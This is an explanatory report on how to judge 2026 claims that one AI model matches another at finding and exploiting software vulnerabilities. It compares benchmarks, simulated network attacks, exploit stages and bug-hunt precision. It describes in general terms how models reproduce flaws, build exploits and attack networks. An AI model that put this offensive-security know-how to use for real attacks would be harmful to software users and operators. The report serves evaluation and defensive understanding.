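# Judging claims that one AI model matches another at finding software vulnerabilities

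## What is being claimed when one model "matches" another

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can find mistakes in a program's code that would let an attacker misuse the program. Defenders can use this ability to find and repair the mistakes, but attackers can also use it to find mistakes to exploit. On 7 April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners because it considered the model so capable at this work. Over the following months, developers, journalists and government testers reported that other models had matched Mythos or come close to it. These included models from OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, and from Chinese companies such as Z.ai.

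A parity claim is a claim that one model equals another at a stated skill. Commentators have read parity claims as proof that the gap between companies, or between the United States and China, is closing. Whether a claim supports that reading depends on what its author means by "hacking" and "matches". People use "hacking" for several different activities, and "matches" for anything from an equal test score to an equal national capability.

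### Vulnerabilities, exploits and attacks on networks

Suppose a photo viewer sets aside 100 bytes of memory for a picture's caption. Each picture file has a length field, a number that gives the caption's length in bytes, and the viewer copies that many bytes into the space without checking that they fit. Ordinary files cause no trouble, but if a file's length field is 5,000, the viewer writes 4,900 bytes over whatever else it had stored in the neighbouring memory.

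The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what it should not. A vulnerability is a zero-day while nobody has discovered it, and an N-day once it is public but many users have yet to install the fix. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, uses the two terms this way. A proof of concept is an input that triggers the vulnerability and so shows that it is real, such as a picture file that makes the viewer crash. An exploit here would be a picture file whose surplus bytes are chosen to make the viewer do what the attacker wants instead of crashing.

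Vulnerability discovery means finding the missing check, with or without a hint about where it is. Exploit development means turning the known flaw into a working attack. Modern systems have defences against this sort of memory error, so getting from a crash to control of the machine can take many steps and is sometimes impossible. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, which they thought would be hard to exploit. The model also found a flaw in the software that keeps cloud customers' machines apart, but failed to build a working exploit for it. A month earlier Anthropic had described its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, treats the two skills separately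 and finds a clear advance by Mythos Preview in exploit development and a much less certain one in discovery.

Attacking a whole network is a third activity. An exploit for the photo viewer might give an attacker control of one employee's computer. To get from there to the company's payroll records, the attacker has to map the network, collect passwords, move from machine to machine and follow a plan for hours. Some of these steps need only a badly configured server, not a software flaw. Anthropic called this wider skill "agentic hacking" in its June 2026 announcement of two later models. Testers measure it on a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack.

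The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, pointed out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that when a model gets stuck halfway through a range, its progress record does not show why. The model may lack the security skill for the next step, or it may be unable to keep a long task going.

Headlines don't distinguish between these activities. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that an OpenAI model had completed a simulated attack on a company network. The first figure in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, from August, was a score on a test built from known vulnerabilities. Someone who read both might conclude that three companies had become equally good at the same task.

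### The releases of 2026

Access to a model affects who can test it and what its success means for security. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can use training, filters and access rules to try to stop the model from helping with misuse. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. AISI noted that the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies and that users can remove such safeguards.

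Anthropic has sold the same underlying model in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 is restricted to vetted defenders and has its cyber safeguards lifted. Fable 5 is generally available, but separate AI systems screen for security-related requests and pass them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Axios reported that Z.ai planned to withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and that it gave selected security partners access in the meantime.

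| Date (2026) | Model | Developer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Selected partners only |
| April | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | General, closed |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic | Mythos 5 for vetted partners; Fable 5 general, with safeguards |
| June | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open weights |
| July | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open weights, announced for the end of the month |
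| 14 August | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Security partners first, then open weights |

Anthropic suspended both of its June models soon after launch. According to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government lifted export controls.

The name "Mythos" has therefore covered several systems, and a claim to have matched it depends on which one is meant. Mythos Preview existed in two versions. AISI first tested an early one and later received a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the model) that did better on its cyber tests. According to Epoch AI, part of the dispute over GPT-5.5 arose because some people who thought it equal to Mythos Preview were looking at results from the early version, which it did roughly match. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber is a security model separate from the GPT-5.5 that the public uses. In June, Axios'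 *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* described GPT-5.5-Cyber as ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

The frontier, meaning the best performance reached by any model at a given date, has advanced since August. This definition includes restricted models. Counting only generally available models would have put the frontier lower in April, when Mythos Preview was open only to partners. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level on OpenAI's own scale of cyber capability, and that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced security features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic followed on 9 November with *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), again one model in two forms. Eight days later, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026),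 the safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Mythos 5.2 lead as of December 2026, and the published results do not settle which is better at security work. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both Astra models completed its hardest cyber range in every finished run, but it had not yet tested another laboratory's model on that range. Anthropic's product page shows Mythos 5.2 well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on one benchmark, but according to a footnote, each laboratory's scores come from different tasks. Among open-weight models, GLM-5.3 had the best cyber scores in the comparison Z.ai published in August.

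### Who produces the evidence

Developers with products to sell supply many of the numbers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing for a stock market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). By August it was building Mythos 5 into security partners' products (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*), and OpenAI was offering approved defenders two tiers of access (*Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*). High cyber scores advertise such services, but they can also bring export controls and demands for regulation, so a developer may sometimes prefer to look less capable. Z.ai has a further reason to publish a favourable comparison, because a score level with the American models is newsworthy.

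Developers also hold evidence that nobody else can see. Carlini and colleagues wrote that over 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would be irresponsible. They conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify, and published cryptographic fingerprints of the withheld documents so that readers could later confirm that the documents had existed. The fingerprints guard against documents being invented later, but they don't show whether the published successes are typical. The security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie raised this problem in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security. They objected that the public had seen a selection of successes but not the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output, and they called for independent auditing.

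AISI comes nearest to meeting that demand. It sells no model, and *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (UK government, 2025) describes its testing team as the largest in any government-backed AI body. AISI studies the gap between open and closed models to estimate how long defenders have to prepare. Its weak point is that it relies on developers for access. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI could test the model before release and with the safeguards off, and such tests need the developer's cooperation. AISI also helps companies fix weaknesses before launch, so it is partly an adviser to the firms it assesses.

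Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the US Department of Commerce and also has nothing to sell. But the US government treats its lead over China as a policy goal, so it has a stake in the result when CAISI measures a Chinese model against American ones.

Academic researchers build public benchmarks, and they gain when others adopt their tests. They have had little direct access to the restricted models. Roughly fifty organisations, most of them large companies, could use Mythos Preview at first, and Schneier and Lie wanted funded access for academics. Outsiders often have to work from other people's figures. Epoch AI did its own analysis, combining about fifteen benchmarks into a single index, but the data are only partly independent because it took many of the values from developers' documents or read them off AISI's charts.

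Security firms are the most mixed group. Irregular, the company behind *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, designs cyber tests, and several AI developers quote results from those tests in their own publications. Aisle sells an AI system for security work and told the press in June that the system was outperforming Mythos in several tests. Graphistry and Semgrep supplied the evaluations behind Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Such firms know the work well, but a company that builds on cheaper models profits when people believe those models are enough.

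A result that goes against its author's interest deserves more trust than one that serves it. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* (2026) contains both kinds. It shows the model narrowly ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the test of known vulnerabilities, but far behind both on exploit development.

### Four claims inside one word

"Matches" can stand for any of four claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

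1. The two models' scores are equal.
2. The two models are equally skilled.
3. The two laboratories are equally capable.
4. The gap between them is narrowing over time.

The sections below test them in this order.

Equal scores are the easiest kind of match to establish, but the comparison must meet four conditions. Both models must have faced the same tasks. Their harnesses, the software that gives a model tools, instructions, memory and repeated attempts, must be comparable. Elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, must be similar. Any gap between the scores must be small enough for chance to explain. Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5.2 with GPT-6 Cyber did not use the same tasks for both models, so it would not establish a match even if the two percentages were identical.

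Two models can get the same score on a test even when one is more skilled. Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview were close to saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them. On newer and harder tests, Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Carlini and colleagues had turned to undiscovered flaws partly because of saturation and partly because a model may remember the answer to a published one. Two models that do equally well on web browsers could also differ on other software, such as hospital equipment. Schneier and Lie expected language models to do best on widely used open-source programs, which resemble their training data, and worse on medical devices or industrial control systems.

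A claim that one laboratory has matched another depends on facts that cyber tests don't measure, such as how each model was trained. According to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise security tasks. According to the model card, all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, the later stage that adapts an existing base model. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for these abilities and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If both accounts are right, the same cyber score could reflect a specialised effort at one company and broad progress at the other. A company that is behind may also have trained its model on the leader's outputs, and Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts to train competing models this way.

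Released models are an incomplete guide to the models a laboratory has. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in June that Chinese developers might well have very good models they had not shown. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, replied in effect that they lacked the chips and data to compete at the frontier. Benchmark scores for released models cannot settle this disagreement.

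A claim that the gap is narrowing needs measurements from at least two dates, made in the same way. The gap is usually measured as a lag, the number of months since the frontier reached the following model's current level. This claim can be true even if the third is false, since a company can gain on a rival that remains far ahead. A single match does not show that the gap is narrowing, particularly if the model matched was not the best available. In June, when Axios described GLM-5.2 as level with Opus 4.8 in agentic ability and asked how quickly China would close the gap, Anthropic already ranked Opus 4.8 below Fable 5. AISI's July study offers better support because it compares lags from two periods. Recent open-weight models lagged by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But AISI cautioned that the result did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce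 the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

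## Identify which skill each benchmark tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Five benchmarks recur in the parity claims of 2026: CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's suite of short security tasks, and AISI's cyber range, The Last Ones. They differ mostly in how much of the work is already done when the model starts.

In open-ended discovery, a model could receive only the source code of the photo viewer that fails to check the length of a caption, and have to work out that something is wrong. In CyberGym's standard task, it would also receive a sentence about the missing check, and would have to make a picture file that crashes the viewer. In ExploitGym, it would receive the crashing picture and have to turn it into an attack. In The Last Ones, it would start inside a company's network and have to reach a protected database. A model can be good at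 one of these tasks and poor at another.

### Reproducing a known vulnerability

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, including FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. All were found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs many random inputs and records the ones that cause crashes. The projects had already fixed these vulnerabilities, which became public between January 2017 and April 2025. Most are errors in handling memory, like the photo viewer's, in C and C++ programs. The benchmark does not test other kinds of mistake, such as a website that lets one customer see another's orders.

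At the standard level, the model gets the program's source code from before the repair, a working copy of the program and a short description of the vulnerability. The descriptions typically give the type of mistake, its cause and its rough location, and half have 24 words or fewer. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote them from programmers' notes on their repairs. The researchers dropped cases where the note was too vague to help.

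The model must produce a proof of concept, which is an input file that triggers the described vulnerability. It can test a file, see what happens and try again. To score the file, the researchers run it on the program from before and after the repair, using a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory. The file passes if the old version crashes and the repaired version does not. The scores are easy to check because nobody has to judge whether the answer is good enough.

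Security researchers call this task reproduction, because someone else has already found and described the vulnerability. In an example from the paper, the description named a function in an image-processing program and the length check that it lacked. GPT-4.1 searched the code for the function's name, examined a sample image of the right type and built a tiny image file. That file did not crash the program, but a slightly changed version did. Reproduction still takes substantial work. The typical project in CyberGym has over 1,000 files and nearly 400,000 lines of code, and the paper cites an earlier estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a vulnerability from a public report. But the model did not have to work out which of the program's many functions might be vulnerable, which is much of the work in open-ended discovery.

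Wang, Shi and colleagues also measured how much a description of the vulnerability helps. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the vulnerabilities without a description and 9.4% with one. The rate rose to 13.1% when the model also saw a report of where the program had crashed, and to 17.1% when it saw the repair as well. The usual CyberGym score comes from the level where the model gets the description, although press reports often present it as a measure of how well a model finds bugs.

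Even the 3.5% measures discovery imperfectly. At that level the model can look for any vulnerability in the program, but it gets credit only for a crash that one particular repair removes. A model that finds a different, still unrepaired vulnerability gets no credit. During the study, the models' files crashed the repaired versions 759 times. These crashes counted as failures, but the researchers traced some of them to nine previously unreported vulnerabilities.

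In a separate, direct test of discovery, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the latest code of 431 projects with no hints. They confirmed 7 new vulnerabilities from GPT-4.1 and 22 from GPT-5, with four found by both models. GPT-5 had also done better at reproduction, and the researchers concluded that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability. Comparing only two models is weak evidence for this, because the rankings would agree half the time even if the two skills were unrelated.

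The original scores were low. Claude Sonnet 4 led on the full set with 17.9%, and GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks when it could reason at length. Scores have since risen so far that saturation is now a concern. The early results are still useful for judging parity claims because they show that similar totals can come from solving largely different sets of tasks. GPT-4.1 scored between 7.2% and 9.4% in each of four harnesses, but together the four runs solved 18.4% of the tasks.

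The developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM all report CyberGym results, so the benchmark is a natural choice for comparing American and Chinese companies. Equal scores support the claim that two models are equally good at confirming a memory error that someone has described to them.

### Turning a vulnerability into an exploit

ExploitBench and ExploitGym both start from a known vulnerability and test how far a model can get toward exploiting it, but they use different material and scoring rules.

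*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web pages' JavaScript code in Google's Chrome browser. Google has hardened V8 heavily and pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these vulnerabilities, even though fixes already exist. The model gets V8's source code, the fix and a short description of the vulnerability, but no input that triggers it.

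Lee and Brumley objected to earlier tests that treated a crash as the end of the task. They divided the path from vulnerability to full exploit into 16 capabilities in five tiers. On the lowest tier, the model's input only has to reach the lines of code changed by the vulnerability's fix. On the second, it has to trigger the vulnerability. On the third, the model must gain controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox, a closed-off area meant to contain the damage from an attack, and on the fourth, to memory outside it. On the top tier, the model takes control of what the program does next and finally makes V8 run instructions of the attacker's choice (arbitrary code execution).

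An automatic checker marks each capability separately, with no AI judge. It uses new random values each time, so copying a memory address from a published exploit earns no credit. Chrome's normal defences stay on throughout.

Each model gets three runs at each vulnerability, with up to 300 turns per run. A turn is one round of thinking and one tool use. The headline results combine the three runs, and a capability counts if the model showed it even once, so they measure the best a model can do rather than how reliably it does it. Claude Mythos Preview typically reached code execution in two of its three runs on the vulnerabilities where it succeeded at least once.

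The results also depend on the help a model gets during a run. In a second set of runs, the testers' software sent reminders when a model seemed stuck or stopped early. With reminders, GPT-5.5 gained access to memory inside the sandbox on 22 vulnerabilities, up from 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, and technical failures cut short about three times as many of its runs. Lee and Brumley therefore used the runs without reminders for their main comparison.

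In the bottom tier, the model is given the repair, so the task mostly tests whether it can understand that repair. Some repairs include a test that triggers the vulnerability. The second tier resembles CyberGym's task with a bigger hint, and exploit development starts at the third tier. Lee and Brumley warn against treating the scores as success rates for real attacks, since an attacker may not know which browser version the victim uses and would need to make the exploit do something useful.

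*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software. It has 898 tasks: 520 from ordinary programs, mostly from CyberGym, 185 from V8 and 193 from the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The team included researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but its academic members designed the benchmark. The model gets the source code, a description and an input that triggers the vulnerability, which is the file it would have to produce in CyberGym, but it does not see the repair. Its exploit must retrieve a secret text, called a flag, that only unauthorised code could reach. Each model gets one two-hour attempt per task, and in the main experiment the standard defences were off.

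Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. No other model solved more than 15. Nobody knows how many of the 898 vulnerabilities can be exploited. All the runs in the study, including some that lasted six hours, solved a combined 239 different tasks. Mythos Preview was still solving more tasks after two hours, so its score under the time limit understates what it can do.

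An attempt counted as a success only if the model retrieved the flag using the intended vulnerability, which AI judges checked by reading the record of each attempt. GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 flags, 90 of them through a different flaw. Mythos Preview retrieved 226, 69 of them through a different flaw. In these cases, the model had usually noticed a more useful flaw close to the intended one. Less often, it decided that the intended vulnerability was a dead end and searched the program for another.

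| ExploitGym result (number of tasks) | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag retrieved through any flaw | 226 | 210 |
| Success through the intended flaw | 157 | 120 |
| – in ordinary programs | 107 | 71 |
| – in V8 | 38 | 27 |
| – in the Linux kernel | 12 | 22 |
| Successes that survived with defences on | 45 | 21 |

Whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 match depends on which result you compare. Mythos Preview retrieved only 8% more flags, but it had 31% more successes through the intended flaw and more than twice as many with the defences on. GPT-5.5 was ahead in the Linux kernel, which the paper describes as an especially strong sign of advanced skill. The models also differed in which tasks they solved. They had 91 in common, while Mythos Preview alone solved 56 and GPT-5.5 alone solved 26.

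The flags that models retrieved through other flaws are evidence of some skill at discovery, but their number is hard to interpret as a score. The programs are old versions with published vulnerabilities, and Wang, Schiller and colleagues note that a model may already have known about some of these vulnerabilities. The count also omits any flaw that a model noticed but could not exploit.

The AI judges introduce a smaller uncertainty. Human experts checked two of them on 58 attempts. The judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, while the one built on Claude made two mistakes, both times crediting an exploit that had used an unrelated flaw. Only the Claude judge marked Mythos Preview's attempts. If it made such mistakes at the same rate, it would have added about five successes to Mythos Preview's total, far too few to explain a lead of 37.

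The two benchmarks can give quite different results on the same software. GPT-5.5 exploited 27 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 vulnerabilities with the defences off, but only 3 of those exploits worked with them on. In ExploitBench, where the defences are always on, it achieved code execution on none of the 41 V8 vulnerabilities in the main runs. A claim that GPT-5.5 "can exploit Chrome's engine" could be based on either study, so the writer needs to specify which defences were on.

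### Security puzzles and simulated networks

AISI's narrow tasks are short, self-contained exercises. They include capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden flag, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The tasks cover vulnerability research, attacks on websites, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

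The full suite has 96 tasks. For comparisons with older models, AISI uses 70 of them, at four levels of difficulty:

- 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience
- 25 for apprentices, with roughly one to three years in security
- 19 for practitioners, with three to ten years
- 8 for experts, with more than ten years

AISI gives each model several attempts at every task and reports the average success rate. It also estimates how long each task would take a human expert. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*, AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more, so the suite is of little use for comparing models that can handle longer tasks.

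Since the suite covers several skills, two models could reach the same average even if one is better at cryptography and the other at attacking websites. AISI's charts for Mythos Preview show its results by level of difficulty, not by skill, so a reader cannot tell whether its strengths differ from another model's.

Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) described AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 as a test of finding vulnerabilities. Many capture-the-flag tasks do involve finding a weakness, but each target is small and known to contain one, and the model usually has to exploit it to get the flag. Lee and Brumley call such challenges constructed puzzles with known solutions. Equal scores on them do not show that two models would find the same number of unknown vulnerabilities in a web browser.

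AISI built The Last Ones to see whether a model can combine the skills that the narrow tasks test one at a time. The range simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate parts. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, groups the steps into nine milestones and describes the final goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model has to do some reverse engineering as well as move through the network.

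The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test its ability to break in. It also has a set of standard security tools and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. AISI usually makes ten attempts with each model and reports the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that reached the end. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range.

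Real companies are harder to attack than the network in The Last Ones. CAISI (2026), in a joint assessment with AISI, notes that the test has no active defenders or defensive software, does not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm, and includes a route through the network that the designers left on purpose. CAISI takes a completed run as evidence that a model can attack a small, weakly defended business by itself once it has access.

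The range is also a single task. Ten attempts show how reliably a model gets through this network, but not how well it would do on others. A model might do well because the route happens to suit it. AISI gives its ranges less weight than its narrow tasks when it compares open-weight and closed models, because it has so few ranges.

Outside researchers cannot download and run The Last Ones. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University in China, offers an open alternative with two sets of tasks. The first has 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities. Of these, 56 were public, 18 were not, and the researchers planted the other 36. The second has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, 113 of which are decoys that play no part in the intended attack. Some networks have antivirus software, traps for intruders or a simulated defender that reacts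 to suspicious activity.

At the lowest of three hint levels, the model gets only the address of a web application or of a network's entry point. In the web tasks, it must then find the vulnerable pages and show that an attack on them works. This is closer to open-ended discovery than CyberGym's standard task, but the model can examine the application only from outside, whereas Mythos Preview's best-known finds came from searching source code.

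GPT-5.5 had the best results of the six models that Liu and colleagues tested, which did not include Mythos Preview. Without hints, it solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks, averaged over three attempts. More specific hints raised these figures to 33.0% and 46.3%. Without hints, Claude Opus 4.7 solved nearly as many web tasks (14.5%) but only 15.0% of the network tasks. Someone who saw only the web results might report that the two models matched. The network comparison is less reliable because Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 attempts, which the team left out of its score. Results also varied a lot between attempts.

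### Matching the claim to the test

The table sorts the tests by the skill that contributes most to a score.

| Test | What the model gets | What it must produce | Size | Main skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, standard level | Unrepaired code and a description of the flaw | An input that triggers the flaw | 1,507 tasks | Reproduction |
| ExploitBench | V8's code, a description and the repair | As many of 16 capabilities as possible | 41 tasks | Reproduction on the lower tiers, exploitation above |
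| ExploitGym | Code, a description and a triggering input | An exploit that retrieves a flag | 898 tasks | Exploitation |
| AISI's narrow tasks | A small target system or puzzle | Usually a hidden flag | 96 tasks | A mixture, including discovery and exploitation |
| The Last Ones | Access to a simulated company network | Data from a protected database | 1 range, 32 steps | Full attack, after entry |
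| AgentCyberRange, web tasks | The address of a web application | A working attack on a flaw | 110 flaws | Discovery from outside, and exploitation |
| AgentCyberRange, network tasks | An entry point to a network | Control of further machines | 8 ranges | Full attack, after entry |

None of these benchmarks mainly tests open-ended discovery in source code. CyberGym's level without hints comes closest, but developers and journalists rarely quote it, and its score leaves out most of the new vulnerabilities a model might find. A claim that two models are equally good at finding unknown flaws in large programs therefore needs other evidence, such as the results of searches for vulnerabilities in real software.

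A single benchmark can also contain more than one comparison. ExploitBench, for example, reports each stage separately. For three of the models, the next table shows the number of vulnerabilities, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in the main runs.

| Stage reached in ExploitBench | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the repaired code | 41 | 41 | 40 |
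| Triggered the vulnerability | 37 | 27 | 23 |
| Gained access to memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 |
| Gained access to memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Took control of what the program does next | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are equal. In the second, which is closest to what CyberGym measures, GPT-5.5 has about three quarters as many successes as Mythos Preview. In the last, GPT-5.5 has none and Mythos Preview has 18. The order of the other two models also changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro is ahead of GPT-5.5 inside the sandbox but never gets out of it. GPT-5.5 did achieve code execution on one vulnerability when it ran in OpenAI's own Codex harness.

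An average over all 16 capabilities hides most of this. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reported that Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 out of 16 on the benchmark's public leaderboard and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51, both with reminders. By that measure GPT-5.5 seems more than halfway to Mythos Preview, because a model earns points for the early stages even if it never completes an exploit. On the same leaderboard, Mythos Preview reached the top tier for 21 vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 for two. These counts are slightly higher than the paper's, but the gap is about as wide. Epoch AI also takes its ExploitBench figures from the leaderboard.

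Lee and Brumley think the eight publicly available models more likely stalled because they lacked the necessary reasoning ability than because they needed more time. The runs stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left and did not bunch up at the limit of 300. This makes it less likely that GPT-5.5 fell behind on the upper stages only because it ran out of turns.

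## Check what a bug hunt in real software shows

Companies also support parity claims by running a model on real programs and reporting the vulnerabilities it finds. Such a hunt can test open-ended discovery, which the benchmarks mostly leave out. But two hunts rarely cover the same code, so their totals are hard to compare. One company may have searched ten times as much software as the other, or counted reports that the other would have rejected as false alarms.

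### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a program contains 20 vulnerabilities and two models search it. Model A reports 10, of which 8 are real. Model B reports 60, of which 12 are real. Precision is the share of a model's reports that are real, so A has 80% and B has 20%. Recall is the share of the real vulnerabilities that the model finds, so A has 40% and B has 60%. F1 combines the two measures:

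F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A's F1 is 53% and B's is 30%. F1 is always closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging every line of code.

B is the better model by a simple count, with 12 vulnerabilities to A's 8, but its user also has to read and dismiss 48 false alarms, compared with two for A's user. How much that matters depends on the user. Cloudflare, an internet company that tested Mythos Preview as one of Anthropic's partners, sets up its search software to over-report so that it misses less. It found Mythos Preview's reports less hedged and easier to reproduce than those of earlier models. This saved its staff time, which a count of vulnerabilities doesn't measure.

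To calculate recall, you need a list of all the real vulnerabilities, and nobody has one for a web browser or an operating system. A bug hunt in such software can measure precision at best. To measure recall, testers have to use code that people have already reviewed and treat the reviewers' list as complete.

Counts also depend on how many times each model scans the code. For *Grounded or Gamed?*, the security firm Semgrep scanned a project with 27 known vulnerabilities five times with each of several models. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 matched in an average scan, each finding 14% of the vulnerabilities. Over all five scans, however, GLM-5.2 found 22% and Opus 4.8 found 15%, because GLM-5.2's finds varied more from one scan to the next.

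In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) ask testers to publish the number of attempts, the false positives, the total cost and the rule for ending the search along with the success rate. Otherwise a developer could quote the cost of the one run that succeeded and leave out hundreds that failed.

### Recognising a vulnerability and finding one

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, several groups gave other models the unpatched code in which it had found its best-known vulnerabilities, to see whether those models would report them too. The groups differed in how much of the search they did for the models.

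In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes a test by Aisle, the security company Fort founded. Aisle cut out the single function that contained each vulnerability and showed it to eight small, cheap models. One vulnerability was in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. Like the photo viewer, the code copied data without checking the length. All eight models spotted the vulnerability, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. A 27-year-old vulnerability in another operating system, OpenBSD, was much subtler. Only one model worked out the whole problem, and another that had spotted the FreeBSD vulnerability called the OpenBSD code "robust". Some of the prompts contained hints about what to consider.

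A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort tested six models three times on each version. They recognised the vulnerability in all 18 runs on the old code, but reported a nonexistent one in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Recall was 100% and precision was 60% (18 of 30 reports were correct).

Precision would be far lower in a whole program, where most functions have no vulnerability. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Aisle's test to telling a needle from a single straw. If one function in 1,000 had a vulnerability and the false-alarm rate stayed at two in three, a model would raise about 666 false alarms for each real find. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary functions, since a repaired function still looks a lot like the faulty one. Even at 1%,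 there would be about ten false alarms per find.

Fort concedes that the models would do no better than this in a search of a whole codebase, and probably worse. But he argues that the model doesn't have to do the searching, because the system around it can pick out promising functions, pass them to the model one at a time and filter out the false alarms afterwards. Small models are cheap enough for such a system to examine everything. Aisle's reported record supports this, with more than 180 externally confirmed entries in the CVE catalogue (a public register of vulnerabilities), including all 12 in a single OpenSSL release. However, Aisle used a range of models, some of them Anthropic's. The record shows that a good system can find serious vulnerabilities without Mythos, but not that it could do so with only the small models from the test.

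Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test that left more of the search to the model. Vidoc, which like Aisle sells a security product, gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 the file containing the vulnerability but didn't tell them which function it was in. The model divided the file into pieces, 42 for FreeBSD, and separate runs of the same model examined each piece. Both models found the FreeBSD vulnerability in all three attempts, as well as one in Botan, an encryption library. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD vulnerability every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully identified the vulnerabilities in FFmpeg or in wolfSSL, another encryption library.

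Each file cost less than $30 to scan, so one pass through a project with 1,000 files, about the size of a typical CyberGym project, could cost up to $30,000. Vidoc's results do not include a count of false alarms. The company also did not try to build exploits, and it thought any remaining gap between Mythos and public models was more likely to be in that work.

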